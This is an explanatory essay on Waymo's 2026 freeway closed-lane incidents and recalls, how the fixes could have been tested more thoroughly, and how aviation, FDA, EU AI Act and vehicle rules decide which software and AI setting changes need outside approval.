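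Waymo began offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The following spring, its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to June, and press reports on California's ban and a second recall, 26E086, give the later ones:

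| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars detect and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
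| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed off with cones |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
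| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

The October and November counts come from the second recall's filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those 11 incidents. They were still dangerous, because people work on foot in construction zones and cars enter them at speed. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone in May, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

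Waymo made another change on 6 November, three days before the November entries. It updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Its cars had therefore entered closed lanes after three attempts to keep them out, in April, June and November.

The June remedy improved how the software recognised construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistants give more help. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, contained only a general promise of improvements. Waymo added the details on 2 July. Neither version includes test results, the number of closures that cars handled correctly,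 or a cause for the defect.

### What would have exposed the incomplete fix

Waymo has not published the tests it ran in June, so the public doesn't know which of them the new software passed. Replaying the 13 entries from April and May would have been an obvious start, but engineers already knew about those events when they wrote the fix. A stricter test would use closures they hadn't seen. For example, they could develop a fix using the Phoenix events and test it on the Bay Area ones.

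Waymo took measures in April after its cars had entered past ramp-closure signs, but in May the cars drove between cones instead. After that, engineers should have expected the next failure to be different again.

Tests also need to cover the full hazard. The June recall concerned construction zones, while the November recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and a crash or a police operation can also close a lane. On 10 November, the police were creating a "traffic break", a rolling roadblock that slows the traffic behind it, and the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past. A test library containing only construction zones would have missed this. A better rule to test is that a car must not enter a closed lane, whatever the reason for the closure.

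In simulation, engineers could vary the reason for the closure, the spacing of the cones, the light and the surrounding traffic. Some tests should include a second hazard, such as a car braking suddenly in the next lane, because one of the faults in May was that the software prioritized other hazards over the construction zone. Without other traffic, the software might pass every test even if that fault remained.

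The June remedy also combined advance information about closures with changes to the driving software, so testing them together could have hidden a weakness in one of them. Suppose advance information keeps cars away from 950 of every 1,000 closures, and the software wrongly enters 10% of the rest:

- closures the cars meet: 1,000 − 950 = 50
- wrong entries: 50 × 0.10 = 5
- failure rate of the whole system: 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%

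If Waymo then expanded to a city where it knew about only 800 of every 1,000 closures in advance, the cars would encounter the other 200 without warning and wrongly enter 20 of them, four times as many as before, with no change to the software. Engineers can find this weakness by running simulations without advance information or help from remote assistants and measuring how often the car enters a closed lane.

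Waymo expanded its freeway service to Austin in September, shortly before the first of the October incidents. The press accounts don't give the locations of the eight incidents up to 6 November, so there is no evidence that the expansion caused them. But an expansion changes which closures the cars encounter, so it is a good reason to repeat the tests.

Checks after release might not have caught the problem quickly. The published counts begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway service resumed. If no cars entered closures before then, even a three-month check would have found nothing wrong. Otherwise, counting entries per closure encountered could have revealed the problem much sooner. The count should include cases in which a remote assistant or the police stopped a car just in time.

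Waymo could also limit the damage while it looks for a complete fix. The 13 entries in spring happened on only three days, and the three cars on 9 November entered the same closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. If enough time passed between cars, the first entry could have triggered an automatic fleet-wide block on that stretch of road.

### Waymo's safety record and the case for speed

Waymo's overall record is much better than a list of its recalls suggests. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In June, Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported the company's figure as 92% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse. Both figures are Waymo's own and depend on how well it matched human drivers to the roads its cars use. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving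 on freeways* offers some outside support, since the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as the company added cars.

That record doesn't show whether the cars are safe around road closures. Crash rates don't count incidents without a collision, and a rate for all roads can hide a problem on freeways. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so the 11 incidents in October and November are about one in 260,000 rides. But most of those rides may not have come near a closed freeway lane. Dividing by the number of closures the cars encountered would be fairer, but Waymo hasn't published that number.

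California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" there because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that its fixes work. Waymo also halted driverless freeway service in other states, and The Straits Times reported that the company was still developing a fix.

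The June fix may have been worth releasing even though it was incomplete. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 138 days from 25 June to 9 November. If there were no others, the daily rate fell by about three-quarters while the service grew. This comparison probably overstates the fix's effect, because the first period begins with an incident and the second includes a summer for which no count is available. Restrictions in April bias the comparison the other way, because they reduced the number of freeway trips in the first period.

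More testing isn't always safer, because people remain exposed to the old fault in the meantime. Suppose a known fault injures one person every ten weeks. A fix would remove it but has a 2% chance of introducing a new fault that injures three people before anyone notices. Another four weeks of testing would catch 80% of such faults:

- expected injuries from waiting: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4
- expected injuries that testing prevents: 0.02 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.048

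Releasing the fix immediately is clearly better on these figures. But if the company can stop using the dangerous function while it tests the fix, the old fault causes no injuries during the wait, so the extra testing is worthwhile.

Waymo could do this on freeways because its cars could take other roads. Avoiding stopped school buses would have meant staying off many ordinary streets at pick-up times. Waymo instead released the school bus fix early, and NHTSA is now examining it in a recall query.

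Stopping freeway service also carries risks. If Waymo's safety claims are right, passengers who switch to human drivers because Waymo trips now take longer are more likely to be seriously injured. Those who stay with Waymo travel more slowly, but on streets with more junctions and pedestrians. Waymo could estimate the effect from its own trip records by counting how many passengers switched and comparing injury rates on freeways and on these streets.

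## Which changes need outside approval

Waymo chose when to release its freeway fixes, and California did not demand proof that they worked until after it had banned the cars from freeways. In aviation and medicine, a regulator may have to approve a change before anyone uses it. Reviewing every change would be impractical, so each regulator needs a way to separate minor changes from significant ones.

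Suppose a regulator has approved the invented hospital alarm with a threshold of 60, at which it flags 70% of patients who deteriorate. To reduce nurses' workload, a hospital administrator raises the threshold to 70, which takes less than a minute. The alarm then flags only 60% of patients who deteriorate. If 500 patients in 10,000 deteriorate, it misses 50 more of them than before.

### Parameter data in aircraft software

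DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software in the United States and Europe, has a category for settings like this threshold, called parameter data items. A parameter data item is a set of data that influences how software behaves without changing the program. Engineers manage it separately from the code and must verify it too.

The standard sets two objectives for this data, which a user group, the EUROCAE/RTCA Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), explains in an informal paper. First, engineers must show that the file contains everything the requirements define and nothing more, and that each value is correct and consistent with the others. Second, they must show that their checks covered every element, because it is easy to miss a value in a large file.

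The software's level determines how much of this applies. Levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. The first objective applies at all four levels. The second applies at levels A to C, and at levels A and B someone independent has to do the checking.

Software can accept a value that is wrong. *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (EUROCAE/RTCA Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020) gives the example of a flight control system that needs adjustment data for each aircraft. The software typically rejects impossible values, but a wrong value within the permitted range could still affect safety. Similarly, the hospital's software would accept any threshold from 0 to 100.

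Whether a change needs new approval depends partly on when the data is filled in. If the values were part of the original certification, changing them requires an analysis of the effects, new verification and re-certification. Some values can't be known that early. For example, an engine controller may need a correction table for its own pressure sensor, because errors in the sensor's readings can make the engine flame out, and there could be thousands of possible tables. Regulators approve the table's size, its permitted values and the plan for checking it. The factory then fills in and tests each table under an approved process.

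Airlines can freely change data only if someone has established that doing so does not adversely affect safety, operational capabilities, the crew's workload, the fixed software or the software's protections. A hospital alarm threshold would fail at least two of these conditions, because changing it affects patients' safety and nurses' workload.

Under aviation's rules, the hospital could not simply change the threshold in a menu, but it might not need a new certificate either. The sensor table is the closest parallel, since the right threshold also varies from site to site. Four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of sepsis cases. A regulator could approve a range and a procedure, and each hospital would then have to test its chosen value on its own records before using it.

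### A trained network as parameter data

Training a neural network sets thousands or billions of numbers, called weights. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) proposes treating these weights as parameter data. The paper's network, developed at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

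The main benefit is that engineers could retrain the network without redoing the records for its code, but they must first show that the code can handle any weights it might receive. Valot and colleagues set the range of future changes in advance by limiting the overall size of the weights to what it was before training, and they require the calculations to stay within bounds for any weights under that limit.

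That limit protects the arithmetic, but a retrained network could stay within it and still get the helicopter's weight badly wrong. Valot and colleagues therefore also required the average error to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. The tested network's error was 1.9%, or 95 kilograms for a helicopter with a 5,000-kilogram maximum. Any retrained version would need the same test.

They also required the network on the aircraft's computer to give exactly the same output as the trained original. Eight of nine configurations did. The ninth used a processor instruction that combines a multiplication with an addition, which changes how the result is rounded. A stricter compiler option fixed the mismatch. Nothing suggests the difference was dangerous, but an engineer could easily have introduced it by changing a compiler setting.

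Network weights fit awkwardly into the parameter data category. An engineer can check a sensor correction against a measurement, but has no independent way to tell whether one weight among thousands is "correct". A checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, can show that the weights haven't changed since training, but not that the training went well. The second objective also loses much of its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. For weights, most of the evidence has to come from testing the whole network on data it hasn't seen.

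### Whether Europe keeps the category

A joint European and American committee is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it adds requirements for training data and models but leaves DO-178C unchanged for the software that runs the models. The duty to verify parameter data therefore still applies, and would cover an ordinary threshold used alongside a network. Treating the network's own weights as parameter data is still a proposal by Valot and colleagues.

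In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. The first edition will cover only software at levels C and D, and only models that stop learning before they go into service.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, is writing its own rules. It proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to the different areas of aviation. In a summary for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists configuration control and change management among the things regulators should look at, but doesn't say whether trained weights count as parameter data. Under EASA's existing guidance, even moving an unchanged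 model to a different computer requires an analysis of which evidence still applies.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has a more basic concern, which is that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how the finished model behaves. This matters for updates because a company can follow an approved retraining process perfectly and still produce a worse model.

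### US rules for medical devices

Most AI medical devices enter the US market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears them as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The manufacturer must apply again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a software change generally needs a new application if it creates a risk of serious harm that the device doesn't already control, or significantly affects the device's clinical performance. A change that only strengthens security, or restores the device to its cleared specification, generally doesn't need one.

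If the alarm's manufacturer changed the built-in threshold from 60 to 70, it would probably have to apply to the FDA again, because the alarm would miss more deteriorating patients. But if the FDA had cleared the alarm with a threshold that hospitals could set anywhere from 40 to 80, a hospital that moved it to 70 would be using the alarm as cleared. Nobody would have to apply, even though the same 50 patients would go unflagged.

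Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance, reissued in August 2025, describes three parts. For the alarm, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Purpose | Invented entry for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | States which changes the manufacturer may make | The threshold may move between 50 and 70 |
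| Modification protocol | Sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them | Test each new value on 10,000 recent stays; the alarm must flag at least 65% of patients who deteriorate |
| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks, and how the changes interact | A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed patients |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that complies with it without applying again. A threshold of 70 is within the permitted range, but it fails the test because the alarm flags only 60% of the patients. The manufacturer would have to choose a lower value or submit a new application.

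A plan like this protects patients only from the harms it measures. If the plan also let the manufacturer lengthen the silence after a dismissed alert, a six-hour silence would pass its checks, because the longer silence delays alerts without changing the share of patients flagged.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance for planned changes. It defines a substantial modification as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the provider carries out itself for some systems.

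If the alarm is a high-risk system and its provider planned for thresholds between 40 and 80, the hospital's move to 70 isn't a substantial modification. If the provider assessed only a threshold of 60, whether the move counts as one depends on whether missing another tenth of deteriorating patients breaches the Act's requirements, including the one for an appropriate level of accuracy. A hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties, so it has a strong reason to stay within the planned range.

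The Act's high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

For the hospital's change, the main difference between the three approaches is what happens inside an approved range:

| Rules | Supplier changes the built-in threshold | Hospital chooses another value in an approved range |
|---|---|---|
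| DO-178C, if it applied to hospitals | Impact analysis, new verification and re-certification | Hospital must verify the value under an approved process |
| FDA | New application if the effect could be significant, unless an authorised plan covers the change | No application |
| EU AI Act | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | No new assessment |

### Road vehicles

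US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale and acts mainly after a defect appears. A company can therefore change a braking delay or an order of priority overnight without asking the agency. States can require their own permits, and California used this power to stop Waymo's freeway service.

Countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, including EU members and Japan, approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, extends this to software updates. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates and must determine whether each update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update. UN rules can also limit a setting directly. Tesla's European cars followed a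 15-second limit on hands-off driving before an alert, so the company could not decide for itself that allowing three minutes was a minor change.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. A named company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives while it is authorised, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

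Two voluntary standards fill some of the gap, though neither gives a regulator the power to block an update. UL 4600, for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the vehicle or its surroundings change, the company has to work out which parts of the argument no longer hold and update them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and requires developers to maintain safety throughout a component's life, including after retraining.

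### Delay against self-assessment

Outside approval can lead to deaths by delaying a good change. If a new threshold would prevent five deaths a year at each of 100 hospitals, a 90-day review would result in about 123 preventable deaths. Manufacturers may also put off small improvements or combine them into one large update, which makes it harder to find the cause if something goes wrong.

Self-assessment has the opposite weakness, because the company that decides whether a change is minor also bears the cost of the delay if the change is major. The company may also misjudge a change in good faith, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it expected to be subtle. Requiring approval doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to decide which changes to submit. The FDA leaves that first decision to the manufacturer, which keeps a record of its reasons. Under the UN regulation, carmakers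 also make the first assessment of their own updates.

Regulators can inspect those records afterwards, but inspections catch few individual mistakes. The invented company makes 1,900 small changes a year, 19 of them dangerous. An inspector who examined 100 of them at random and always recognised a dangerous one would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, but on average would find only one of the 19. Inspections are more useful for checking whether the company has a sensible way of sorting its changes.

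Plans approved in advance are the best compromise for changes a company can foresee, because the argument about what counts as safe happens before anyone is in a hurry. They don't help with unexpected faults. For those, a regulator could let the company restrict the dangerous function at once but require approval to restore it. Waymo could have stopped freeway driving immediately under such a rule, but it would have had to show a regulator its test results before resuming in June. The regulator might still have missed the weakness in the fix.

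This compromise works less well for an alarm, because switching it off is also dangerous. Lowering the threshold isn't necessarily the cautious choice either, because it can worsen alarm fatigue. An urgent threshold change might instead go ahead for a limited time at a few hospitals while the regulator reviews the first results.

### Changes that nobody outside reviews

Several consequential changes fall outside all of these procedures. A hospital can often decide who receives an alert and how long the software stays silent after someone dismisses one. If the device allows those choices, its manufacturer hasn't changed anything and has nothing to submit. A hospital committee at the University of Michigan made this kind of choice when it set the sepsis threshold at 6, within the supplier's suggested range.

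Outside review can also miss interactions between products. A regulator may review new software for a mammography machine as a change to that machine, without considering its effect on another company's AI. In Scotland, such an upgrade roughly tripled the share of women whom the AI flagged, although the AI's code and threshold had not changed.

General-purpose chatbots also largely fall outside medical device rules when their developers don't market them for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI could add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training without asking a health regulator for approval, even though people were already consulting ChatGPT about medicines and suicidal thoughts.

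A hospital can close the first of these gaps without waiting for a regulator. It could follow aviation and treat its alarm settings as data that someone must verify. Before the threshold moved from 60 to 70, someone other than the person who proposed the change would test the new value on the hospital's own records and find that it misses 50 more patients in every 10,000 stays. The hospital would then have to decide whether a quieter ward justified missing those patients.
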